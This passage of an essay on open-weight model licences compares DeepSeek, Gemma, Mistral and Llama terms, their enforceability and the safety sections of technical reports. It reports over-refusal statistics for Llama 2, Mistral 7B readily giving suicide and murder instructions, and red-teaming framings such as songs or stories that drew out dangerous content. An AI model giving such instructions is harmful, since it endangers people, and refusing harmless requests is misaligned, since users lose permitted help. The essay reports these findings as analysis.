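Version 1.0 of DeepSeek's licence is dated 23 October 2023, three months after Llama 2 came out (DeepSeek, 2023). The text is the Stable Diffusion licence with a few changes. DeepSeek's preamble changes the opening words from "Multimodal generative models" to "Large generative models" and drops the mention of artists, but is otherwise nearly identical to the original, including a remark about taking "inspiration from open source permissive licenses". Most of the definitions, the grants of rights, the duty to pass on the restrictions and the disclaimers also match.

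DeepSeek must have worked from the Stable Diffusion licence or a close copy, since the BLOOM licence has a different preamble. DeepSeek's list also lacks the two BLOOM restrictions that Stable Diffusion's developers dropped.

Nine of the eleven restrictions carry over, seven of them unchanged. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | DeepSeek, October 2023 |
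|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Forbidden | No rule |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | Forbidden | No rule |
| Military use | No rule | Forbidden "in any way" |
| Content that regulators deem inappropriate | No rule | Forbidden |
| Personal information | Forbidden if it "can be used to harm an individual" | Forbidden "without due authorization or for unreasonable use" |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Forbidden, as is infringing anyone's lawful rights |
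| Latest version | Users must make reasonable efforts to run it | No such duty |
| Law and courts | Not specified | China, with courts in Hangzhou |

Neither new ban has Meta's wording. The ban on inappropriate content more likely comes from Chinese regulation. Klyman notes that China adopted rules in July 2023 that require generative AI providers to stop users from doing anything illegal with their services. In the terms for its online service, DeepSeek forbids content that would subvert state power or undermine national unity, in nearly the same words that the Chinese company Baidu uses.

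DeepSeek's military ban is harder to trace. Llama 2 had one first, and DeepSeek could have taken the idea from Meta and shortened the wording. But OpenAI's usage policy also banned "military and warfare" until January 2024, so Meta was not the only possible source. DeepSeek's licence also lacks Meta's user threshold and output clause, so there is no sign that its lawyers used Meta's documents.

### Google's mixture

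Google released its Gemma models in February 2024 with a licence and a separate list of forbidden uses. Much of the licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), comes from OpenRAIL. The clearest sign is its definition of "Model Derivatives". Like the definitions in the BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences, it covers any model made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters" or outputs so that the new model will "perform similarly", and it names the same two methods of distillation.

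Google also requires anyone who passes Gemma on to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement, another phrase from OpenRAIL. Gemma's terms contain the OpenRAIL clause on restricting misuse "remotely or otherwise", which Databricks used too.

Google's terms require distributors to include a "Notice" text file containing a sentence that Google supplies. This is closer to Llama 2's licence, which has a similar requirement, than to the 2022 licences, which have none. But Google could have taken the idea of the file from Apache 2.0, as Meta did, and added a standard sentence independently.

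The list of forbidden uses in Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) repeats nearly all of the company's earlier *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), in the same order and almost the same words, with "Gemma or Model Derivatives" in place of "the model". Google had published the earlier policy for its own online services on 14 March 2023, four months before Llama 2, so it did not need Meta's policy to write most of Gemma's. The 2023 policy also banned attempts to get round safety filters, which put Google ahead of Meta on that point.

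For Gemma, Google added five items to the older list, and each has a counterpart in the policy Meta had published seven months earlier.

| Subject | Gemma, February 2024 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any individual's or entity's rights" | "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third-party rights" |
| Private data | "inferring sensitive personal or private information about individuals" without the consents "required by applicable laws" | "infer health, demographic, or other sensitive personal or private information" without the consents "required by applicable laws" |
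| Defamation | "defamatory statements, images, or audio content" | "defamatory statements, images, or other content" |
| Unlicensed practice, among illegal activities | "illegal or unlicensed practice of any vocation or profession" | "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" |
| Unlicensed practice, among deceptive content | "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" | The same words |

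The last row is the best evidence of borrowing. Both companies continue with the same examples in the same order, "financial, legal, medical/health, or related professional practices", and the two clauses differ only in their first word, which is "Engage" in Meta's and "Engaging" in Google's. Two drafters would be unlikely to produce a small oddity like the slash in "medical/health" independently.

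Google's policy also bans unlicensed practice twice, once under misleading content and once under illegal activities, where readers would expect it. The ban under illegal activities has its own list of professions, which includes accounting. A single drafter would be unlikely to write the same rule twice, so someone probably merged two lists without noticing the overlap.

Both policies could still have taken the wording from an older document. That document isn't OpenRAIL, which bans medical advice but does not mention professional licences, or Google's 2023 policy, which has only a rule against misleading claims of expertise. A simple search for the phrase finds no earlier text, but it could have missed one, because companies revise and delete their policies and law firms keep private templates. The shared wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google's lawyers consulted Meta's policy.

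Google took little from Meta's policy, if it drew on it at all. It did not adopt Meta's bans on military use, guns and heavy machinery, or the duty to disclose known dangers. It kept its own rules against pornography and against automated decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, rules that Meta's policy lacks.

Both companies later released models without these rules. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) still cover the older Gemma models, but Gemma 4 has a separate licence.

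### How widely developers adopted use restrictions

Three or four licences are too few to show what most developers did. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted the licences of 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024. Apache 2.0 was the most common, at 38.1%. RAIL licences came second at 24%, or 41,700 repositories. That was nearly twelve times the 3,566 that used the Llama 2 licence, which Meta had released half a year earlier.

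RAIL licenses had also begun to spread before Meta released Llama 2. The number of repositories using them rose from 209 in September 2022 to 4,035 in January 2023, six months before that release, mainly because thousands of people modified Stable Diffusion and uploaded their versions.

These counts are weaker evidence of developers' convictions than they seem, because anyone who uploads a modified Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions, and the easiest way is to keep the licence. RAIL licences also ranked lower when measured by downloads, in fourth place behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

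McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen RAIL licences for well-known projects. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and they felt that ordinary open-source licences did not address this. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise", which helps explain why people reuse existing ones. Four interviews are very few, and all four developers had already chosen use restrictions.

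McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences, including Llama 2's, and found that almost all covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most also had a rule on privacy. The other rules varied between licences, and the researchers called for more standardisation.

Klyman looked at companies instead of repositories and found 127 distinct prohibitions in 30 policies collected by April 2024. Every policy forbids illegal content, and 26 explicitly forbid misinformation, but only seven mention weapons. Meta's policy has 44 of the 127 prohibitions, and no other open-weight developer's policy has more. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 prohibitions, slightly more than the closed developers' 20. One of Klyman's explanations is that a long list has little downside for an open-weight developer, since it often cannot enforce the list anyway.

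If Meta's policy had become a template, other developers' policies should resemble it. Klyman compared developers in pairs, calculating their agreement as the share of the 127 prohibitions that both had or both lacked. Google and Meta were among the developers least like the rest. Each had 70% agreement or less with at least 15 other developers.

However, this measure makes short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six prohibitions and the American company Together had seven. Even if none of these were the same, the two policies would differ on only 13 of the 127 and agree on about 90%. Long policies such as Meta's will therefore tend to look unusual. Klyman examined Google's policy for its online services and DeepSeek's terms of use rather than the Gemma and DeepSeek documents compared above, so the survey is not evidence for or against borrowing in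 those documents.

Databricks copied the commercial terms of its DBRX licence from Meta, but its list of forbidden uses agrees with BigScience's on more than 90% of the prohibitions, and both contain an unusual rule against automated posting online. Databricks seems to have used Meta's terms to protect itself against competitors and OpenRAIL's to prevent misuse.

Some people in the field expect developers to have a use policy. Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that attaching restrictions on harmful use is now considered good practice, and their first example is OpenRAIL. This is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, but it concerns having a list of restrictions, and there is much less agreement on what the list should include.

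Governments have also given developers reasons to publish use policies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose which use policies apply, but doesn't require them to ban any particular use. California's AI Transparency Act goes further by requiring providers to make licensees keep the hidden labels that mark content as AI-generated, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled them. As laws like these take effect, it becomes harder to attribute a developer's decision to publish a policy to any one company's example.

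Some open-weight licences still restricted use in 2026. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), an August note from the law firm Cooley for businesses that use open-weight models, warns that the licences are increasingly customised and may limit acceptable uses. It calls the licence the first legal issue for many of these businesses.

### Whether anyone can enforce the rules

OpenAI cited its usage policies when it closed the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. A company that releases open weights has no such account to close, so it would have to go to court to enforce its rules.

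Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued anyone over its responsible-use terms, although misuse was easy to find. People have modified open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the usual licences forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, brought a case over such images in 2024. Meta's takedown requests over the leaked Llama concerned unauthorised copies rather than harmful uses, and Henderson and Lemley say Meta gave up when people began to contest them.

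There may be a legal reason for this restraint. An open-source licence depends on copyright. It permits copying that would otherwise be unlawful, and anyone who breaks its conditions loses that permission. But Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights, because they are numbers that a training program calculates. If they are right, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy the weights, so the developer cannot enforce the conditions by threatening to withdraw it.

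The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may have agreed to nothing. The OpenRAIL duty to pass on the restrictions is meant to close this gap by having each recipient accept them from whoever supplied the copy. Klyman reports the objection that the supplier has no duty to act against a recipient who breaks the rules, and that the original developer cannot sue that recipient because the two have no contract.

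In the United States, even a valid contract might not be enforceable, because federal copyright law can override a contract claim that is really an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley expect output clauses like the one in Llama 2 to be the most vulnerable, since these clauses restrict the use of text that nobody owns. They think rules against harmful use are more likely to hold up. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which are separate from copyright. So the output clause, which Alibaba copied from Meta's terms, may be harder to enforce than the rules against harmful use, which it left out.

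Meta also has a particular reason to avoid a test case. It has repeatedly tried to stop other companies from collecting data from its social networks, partly through its terms of use. If Meta sued over Llama and lost, the ruling could weaken those terms as well.

Defenders of use restrictions do not claim that courts will enforce them often. BigScience argues that the rules deter people even when nobody is enforcing them, because the licensor could start at any time. Klyman expects businesses to comply to avoid legal risk, and adds that most users have no wish to produce forbidden content. The rules probably have the most effect on users who are least likely to cause harm. These arguments seem right for a bank or a hospital with a legal department, but they are much less convincing for a fraudster, who is already breaking the law and is unlikely to worry about a licence as well.

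A company can benefit from publishing a list of prohibited uses even if it never enforces it. Klyman notes that these policies shift responsibility to users, and that Meta's Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. Klyman also suggests that some firms may publish a policy mainly to look responsible, since a policy they don't enforce places no burden on them.

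Meta has used its policy this way with officials. When a US government agency asked for comments on the risks of open models in 2024, Meta answered that its policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Henderson and Lemley advise lawmakers not to rely on such assurances until a court has tested one, and to forbid harmful uses by statute instead. The benefits to the publisher also help explain why companies that owed nothing to Meta would write similar lists.

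### The military ban and its exceptions

The best-known test of Meta's policy concerned its ban on military use. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built on Llama 2. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* says they hoped to use it for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters reported the paper on 1 November. The policy had not stopped the researchers from using Llama 2 or from naming it in their paper.

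That same month, Meta opened Llama to the American military. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use the models, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called such uses "responsible and ethical" and did not mention the ban. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the decision as an exception to the acceptable use policy.

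Meta soon widened the exception. From late 2024, it gave Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom access for national security work. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

A licensor can make exceptions to its own rules, and BigScience invites users to ask for one if they think a forbidden use would do no harm. But Meta did not update the text of its policy to reflect the exceptions it had made. The Llama 4 version of April 2025 still forbids "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and does not mention the governments and contractors that Meta had exempted five months earlier. A developer that copied the clause from Meta in 2025 would have adopted a stricter rule than the one Meta was applying.

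## Developers that chose standard open-source licences

On 27 September 2023, ten weeks after Llama 2 came out, the French start-up Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0, with no user threshold, output clause or list of forbidden uses. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), people could use the model "without restrictions", and it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark at little more than half the size. The release gave people who disliked Meta's terms a good alternative.

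Mistral explained its approach the same day in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It wanted to offer an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly", and argued that developers who have the weights can set their own guardrails instead of depending on a provider's choices. A list of forbidden uses would have fitted badly with that argument. Mistral also announced that it would sell proprietary models alongside the open ones.

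### Mistral's restricted licences and its return to Apache

Mistral has changed its mind about licences several times since then. The table gives a selection of its open-weight models.

| Date | Model | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2024 | Codestral | Mistral's Non-Production License |
| July 2024 | Mistral NeMo | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral's Research License |
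| November 2024 | Pixtral Large | Mistral's Research License |
| January 2025 | Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | Modified MIT, with a revenue limit |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT, with exceptions for high-revenue companies |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Modified MIT, with a separate licence for hosting businesses |

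The first change came with Codestral, a model for writing code. Mistral AI (2024) explained that partners were building "high-margin products" with its models, and that this did not always help Mistral pay for its research or stay independent. The new licence allowed people to use Codestral for testing, research, evaluation and personal projects, but not to supply it to anyone as part of a business, even free of charge. Companies that wanted to do so had to pay for access through Mistral's own online service. Willison, in *68 posts tagged “mistral”*, called the licence "extremely restrictive", but credited Mistral for describing the model as "open-weights" rather than open source.

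For much of 2024, Mistral's terms for its best models were much tighter than Meta's custom licence. Mistral kept Apache 2.0 mainly for smaller or more experimental models. It released Large 2 on 24 July 2024, the day after Llama 3.1 came out, and Willison noted that Large 2 was the less open of the two. A small company could build a product on Llama 3.1 for free but had to pay to do the same with Large 2. In October, Willison found it hard to get excited about two small Mistral models with restrictive licences when Llama 3.1 and 3.2 were available.

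Mistral changed course on 30 January 2025, when it renewed its "commitment to using Apache 2.0 license for our general purpose models" in *Mistral Small 3* (2025) and said it would gradually stop using the research licence. It would still sell specialised models, such as those for code completion. Mistral did not say why, but it mentioned DeepSeek twice in the announcement and called DeepSeek-R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology". DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence earlier that month. Mistral had promised in 2023 to lead the open-model community, so it would have been awkward to keep charging for its weights while a Chinese rival gave away a stronger model.

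In 2025 Mistral kept this commitment only for the general-purpose models it opened, since Medium 3 stayed proprietary. In December it released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. The licence for its coding model Devstral 2 had a revenue limit, which also applied to fine-tuned versions according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open coding model Devstral 2 claims sevenfold cost advantage*, but a smaller version was under Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (16 March 2026), Mistral described the Apache licence as "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI".

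Six weeks later Mistral released Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence that makes exceptions for companies with high revenue. Medium 3.5 handles conversation, reasoning and code in one model, so it is hard to class as specialised. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code* described the licence as a break from those of Large 3 and Small 4.

Mistral moved further from Apache with Mistral Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company released the weights on 29 October 2026. They came with the new Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes as a short, modified MIT licence with one large exception. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence for any commercial use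 of the model. Everyone else may use, change and pass on the weights, for profit or not, as long as they include the licence notice.

If Mistral was following another developer by late 2026, it was Moonshot. Mistral's definition of "Model as a Service" has the same test of meaningful control as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier, and the same exception for businesses that only relay requests. Mistral left out Moonshot's revenue threshold, so its rule applies to hosting companies of any size, but it also left out the requirement to display the model's name.

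### DeepSeek and Alibaba give up their own licences

DeepSeek made a simpler change. It had released its earlier models under two licences, MIT for the code and its own licence for the weights. *DeepSeek-R1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, notes that R1 has only the MIT licence and quotes DeepSeek's explanation, "MIT licensed for clear open access". The MIT licence doesn't forbid military use or any of the other uses that DeepSeek's own licence had banned. It also doesn't restrict what developers do with a model's outputs, so they could train their own models on R1's answers. Meta allowed them to do this with Llama's answers only if the new model's name began with "Llama".

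The post adds that an MIT licence does not make R1 open source by the Initiative's definition for AI, which also requires information about the training data. The same is true of Apache 2.0, because a standard licence gives people broad rights over the files they receive but does not require the developer to release anything more. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists that model's weights as Apache-licensed but reports finding no information on the training data.

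DeepSeek's latest safeguard, its December 2026 policy, applies before a model is released. A company can withhold weights on its own, whereas a list of forbidden uses depends on users obeying it.

Alibaba moved to standard licences more gradually. It still used its own licence for one Qwen2.5 model in September 2024. It released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025, but returned to custom terms for its larger Qwen3.8 models in August 2026.

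### What Google removed with Gemma 4

Google gave the fullest explanation of its change. It released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) notes that this was the first Gemma generation under Apache 2.0. One of its reasons was "clarity", so that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", meaning Google's own terms. Google also praised Apache's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development", and said developers should be free to adapt the models however they saw fit. In a separate launch notice, also titled *Gemma 4*, Google said it had "listened closely to what innovators need next".

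The table compares the terms that Google still applies to earlier Gemma models with those of Apache 2.0.

| Subject | Earlier Gemma models | Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Google's list | None |
| Passing on restrictions | Required, as a binding term in the user's own agreements | No such duty |
| Offering the model over the internet | Counts as distribution, so most of the duties apply | No duties, since nobody receives a copy |
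| Models trained on outputs to imitate Gemma | Count as derivatives | Outputs not mentioned |
| Google's power to restrict use remotely | Reserved | None |
| Breach of the terms | Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy | No duty to delete |
| Giving recipients a copy of the licence | Required | Required |
| Marking changed files | Required | Required |

The change matters most to people who build on the model for others. A start-up that fine-tuned an earlier Gemma model and sold access to it had to include Google's restrictions in its own customer terms. It also had to accept that those restrictions might change, because Google reserved the right to update its list of forbidden uses, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy 2024-02-21*. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence has no such list, so a start-up using that model has no Google restrictions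 to pass on to customers. Developers who receive a model under Apache 2.0 also keep those terms even if Google licenses its next model differently.

Google's rules still apply to some people who use Gemma 4. According to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, on Google's developer forum, anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google AI Studio, an online service for developers, must follow Google's general terms and its Prohibited Use Policy, because they are using Google's service instead of hosting the weights themselves. Google can cut off AI Studio users who break its rules. It dropped those rules for people who host the weights themselves, against whom it would have had to enforce them in court.

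### Small models and large ones

By autumn 2026, several developers were using a standard licence for small models and their own terms for large ones. Mistral licensed Small 4 under Apache 2.0 and Large 4 under a modified licence, and Alibaba divided its Qwen3.8 models similarly. Meta licensed Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, and Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, under a custom licence. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Muse Glimmer runs on a home computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Google's largest Gemma 4 model has only 31 billion parameters, and the company keeps its flagship Gemini models closed.

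The likely reason is that different groups tend to run small and large models. People can run a small model on their own machines, and few of them would otherwise have paid the developer much. Large models need expensive hardware: the standard version of Mistral Large 4 takes eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and KIberblick concludes that most teams would need a data centre or a hosting company to use it. Hosting companies compete directly with Mistral, which sells access to the same model. Meta's desktop demonstration of Muse Spark Open used two high-end Macs, but Meta also lists several hosting companies that offer the model.

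This pattern has exceptions. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 even though it was far too big for a home computer, and DeepSeek-R1, also a large model, had a standard licence too. But the pattern fits the 2026 releases well, and it suggests that developers are most willing to choose a standard licence when they have little revenue to lose.

### Why developers changed their terms

Competition for developers probably explains much of the shift in 2025. Mistral returned to Apache 2.0 in the same month that DeepSeek chose MIT, and its announcement praised DeepSeek's work. Once a strong model is available on less restrictive terms, a similarly capable rival needs some other advantage to attract users. Willison had complained in 2024 that Mistral's small models gave people little reason to choose them over Meta's, which had less restrictive terms at the time.

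Gemma is a problem for this explanation, because its old licence terms had not obviously kept developers away. By April 2026, Google counted more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 variants made by other people, nearly all of them under those terms. Google may still have lost businesses that decided against Gemma before downloading it, and these figures would not include them. It may also have expected tougher competition in 2026 than before.

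Familiarity also matters to the lawyers who have to approve a model before a company can use it. A lawyer who has approved Apache 2.0 many times will need much less time than one reading a new licence. Google's remarks about clarity make the same point from the developer's side. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model* went further, recommending the Apache version of Devstral partly because there was "no need to check with legal", but careful companies check everything.

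An unfamiliar clause in Mistral Large 4's licence can leave companies unsure how it applies to them. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that lets customers type whatever they like into the model. KIberblick notes that the licence does not define when such customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", and advises companies in this position to ask Mistral first, which companies using Small 4 do not need to do.

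Even developers that set their own terms seem to value a familiar text. Meta drafted full licences, but Moonshot and Mistral added exceptions to the MIT licence, so most of their users need to read only the added part. The name "modified MIT" also makes a restricted model sound more open than it is, which may be part of the appeal. VentureBeat called the terms of Mistral's Devstral 2 "open-ish".

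The third possible explanation is that developers stopped believing in rules against harmful use. I found no support for this in the companies' statements, and the evidence from their actions is mixed.

None of these developers said that rules on how people use models had failed. Google kept its own rules for people who use its servers, which suggests that it mainly doubts whether such rules can be enforced on downloaded copies, rather than whether they are useful.

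Mistral has relied on Large 4's own safeguards. It acknowledged that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems and promised to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. People who run their own copy will get those improvements only if they install a newer version. According to KIberblick, the licence puts no further conditions on ordinary products. Mistral had no use rules for Mistral 7B either, so their absence from Large 4 doesn't show that it had tried such rules and decided they didn't work.

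### Counting models and counting downloads

Licence counts can give a misleading idea of what developers prefer. Apache 2.0 was already far ahead of the Llama 2 licence in the January 2024 count by McDuff and colleagues, but that count predates DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

The 100,000 Gemma variants would distort a count of repositories, as the modified copies of Stable Diffusion did, because their makers had to pass on Google's restrictions. As people upload variants of Gemma 4, the share of Apache models will probably also grow without thousands of people each choosing that licence.

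Download counts reflect use more closely, and they can rank licences differently, as they did for RAIL licences in 2024. But they are also flawed, because a company may download the same file many times for its servers, or download it once and serve millions of people. Neither figure shows whether anyone chose a model because of its licence.

### The cost of leaving

DeepSeek kept its own licence for about fifteen months before it released R1 under the MIT licence, and Google kept its Gemma terms for a little over two years before dropping them with Gemma 4. Google seems to have gained goodwill from the change. *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4* presents the new licence as an answer to developers' long-standing criticism of terms that were "permissive but controlled". This is one trade publication's judgement, but it agrees with Willison's welcome for Muse Glimmer. If open-weight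 developers had felt bound to attach use rules, dropping them should have hurt both companies in some way.

Developers have drawn more complaints for leaving Apache 2.0. Willison objected to Codestral's terms, and users asked Alibaba why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did not have an Apache licence. KIberblick wrote that the licence for Mistral Large 4 was more generous than many had feared.

The complaints have done Mistral little visible harm. Large 4 was available through OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as Mistral's own service, so major distributors were still willing to carry it. Mistral also departed from its January 2025 promise fifteen months later, when it released Medium 3.5 on other terms. Many users now expect a standard licence, but the largest developers still use other terms for models they think are worth charging for.

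## Safety testing in technical reports

Meta published about a dozen pages of safety tests for Llama 2. Ten weeks later, in September 2023, Mistral released its first model and published none. People who want to build on a model can use a safety section to check how the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and how often it still fails, though the section doesn't bind anyone in the way a licence does. If other developers began publishing such sections because Meta had, that would arguably be a more useful legacy than a list of forbidden uses that nobody enforces.

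### What Meta disclosed about Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues first ran a classifier for hateful language over a sample of the English training data and found that about 0.2% of documents were probably toxic. Meta kept these documents, reasoning that a model that has seen hate speech can learn to detect it and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about minority groups. The researchers also found "he" and its forms in 51% of the documents with gendered pronouns, compared with 28% for "she". Almost 90% of the data was in English, so they warned that the model might not suit other languages.

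Meta then used three methods to train the chat version to be safe. The first was supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a dangerous answer, and then the answer the model should give. They varied the topic and the style of attack, such as role play, false premises or deliberate misspellings. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and Meta moved on to the second method.

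The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a hostile prompt, compared several of the model's answers and picked the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusted the chat model to earn higher scores. It trained a separate reward model for helpfulness because the two goals can conflict. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is safe but unhelpful, and it might be difficult to train a single reward model to recognize when each goal matters.

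Meta combined the two scores with a simple rule. If p is the prompt, g the answer, R_s the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, then the combined score R_c was:

- R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p) if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or if R_s(g | p) was below 0.15
- R_c(g | p) = R_h(g | p) in all other cases

An answer that looked dangerous therefore could not make up for it by being useful. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

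The third method was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, which tended to make the answer safer. It then trained the model on the prompt and the safer answer, without the instruction, so that the model would behave as if the instruction were always there. The method sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

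Meta also tested whether safety training made the model less helpful. It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which is a reason for some caution.

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They found, for example, that early versions often gave dangerous content when asked for it as a song or story. Meta fed the results back into training and measured how many successful attacks each tester wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Some testers checked whether the models would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber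 weapons. Meta described these findings as "marginal" and gave no figures.

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with other chat models on about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three raters judged each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it one of the two lowest scores. Llama 2-Chat did about as well as ChatGPT or better. On ToxiGen, an automated test for hateful language, the share of toxic output from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.60% before tuning to 0.01% after it. Meta also released the untuned version for anyone to download, and told developers to do substantial safety tuning before using it.

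Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the tests' content standards probably favoured their own model, and that the results depended on the prompts and on raters' subjective judgements. Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, violated those standards less often partly because it gave very short answers, which raters also found less helpful.

The Llama 2 paper also reports false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request. These were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. False refusals became more frequent with more safety training.

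Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model for lack of red teaming but still published its scores. The delay is the paper's clearest example of testing affecting what Meta released.

### Six items to compare

The Llama 2 paper suggests a checklist for other developers' reports:

- **Training data:** does the developer analyse harmful or skewed content in the data?
- **Safety training:** does it explain its method?
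- **Red teaming:** does it describe who attacked the model and how well they did?
- **Numerical results:** does it give figures for harmful or biased output?
- **Dangerous capabilities:** does it test for help with weapons, hacking or similar severe harms?
- **Limits:** does it admit what the tests missed and where the model still fails?

Few of these practices began with Meta. Touvron and colleagues credit earlier research, much of it from Anthropic, for context distillation, and they compare their set of borderline prompts to one OpenAI had used.

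The table applies the checklist to Mistral's first paper and to Google's reports on four generations of Gemma. It covers only what the developers disclosed, and a company may test a model thoroughly without publishing anything about it.

| Model | Training data | Safety training | Red teaming | Numerical results | Dangerous capabilities | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Toxicity, demographics, languages | Three methods in detail | Over 350 people, with success rates | Human ratings and benchmarks | Weapons, no figures | Detailed |
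| Mistral 7B (October 2023) | None | None, but an optional safety prompt | None | One test of 175 prompts | None | None on safety |
| Gemma 1 (February 2024) | Filtering | Brief | Internal, no figures | Human ratings and benchmarks | None | Yes |
| Gemma 2 (June 2024) | Filtering | Brief | Synthetic attacks, no violation rate | Human ratings and benchmarks | Five areas, mostly with figures | Yes |
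| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Filtering | Brief | Synthetic attacks, no violation rate | None | Weapons knowledge, no figures | Brief |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Filtering | Brief | Automated and human tests, no figures | None | None | Brief |

None of the later reports analyzes training data the way Meta's did. The law now influences what developers disclose about training data more than any developer's example does. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemma 4 family.

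### Mistral's case for leaving safety to others

Mistral's first critics compared it with Meta. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, put 178 questions to Mistral 7B and published the answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model would readily give instructions for suicide and murder. Röttger was most bothered that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all. It had either run no safety tests or not published the results, while presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, "where safety was a key design principle". Mistral later added a note to its release page saying that the model had no moderation mechanism.

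This is good evidence that Llama 2 had raised expectations, at least for one researcher. Röttger thought a well-funded company had a responsibility to be open about safety, and he publicly blamed Mistral for not doing so. Brennan and co-authors think norms work this way. But 404 Media also found people on Twitter praising Mistral's release, most of whom supported faster AI development.

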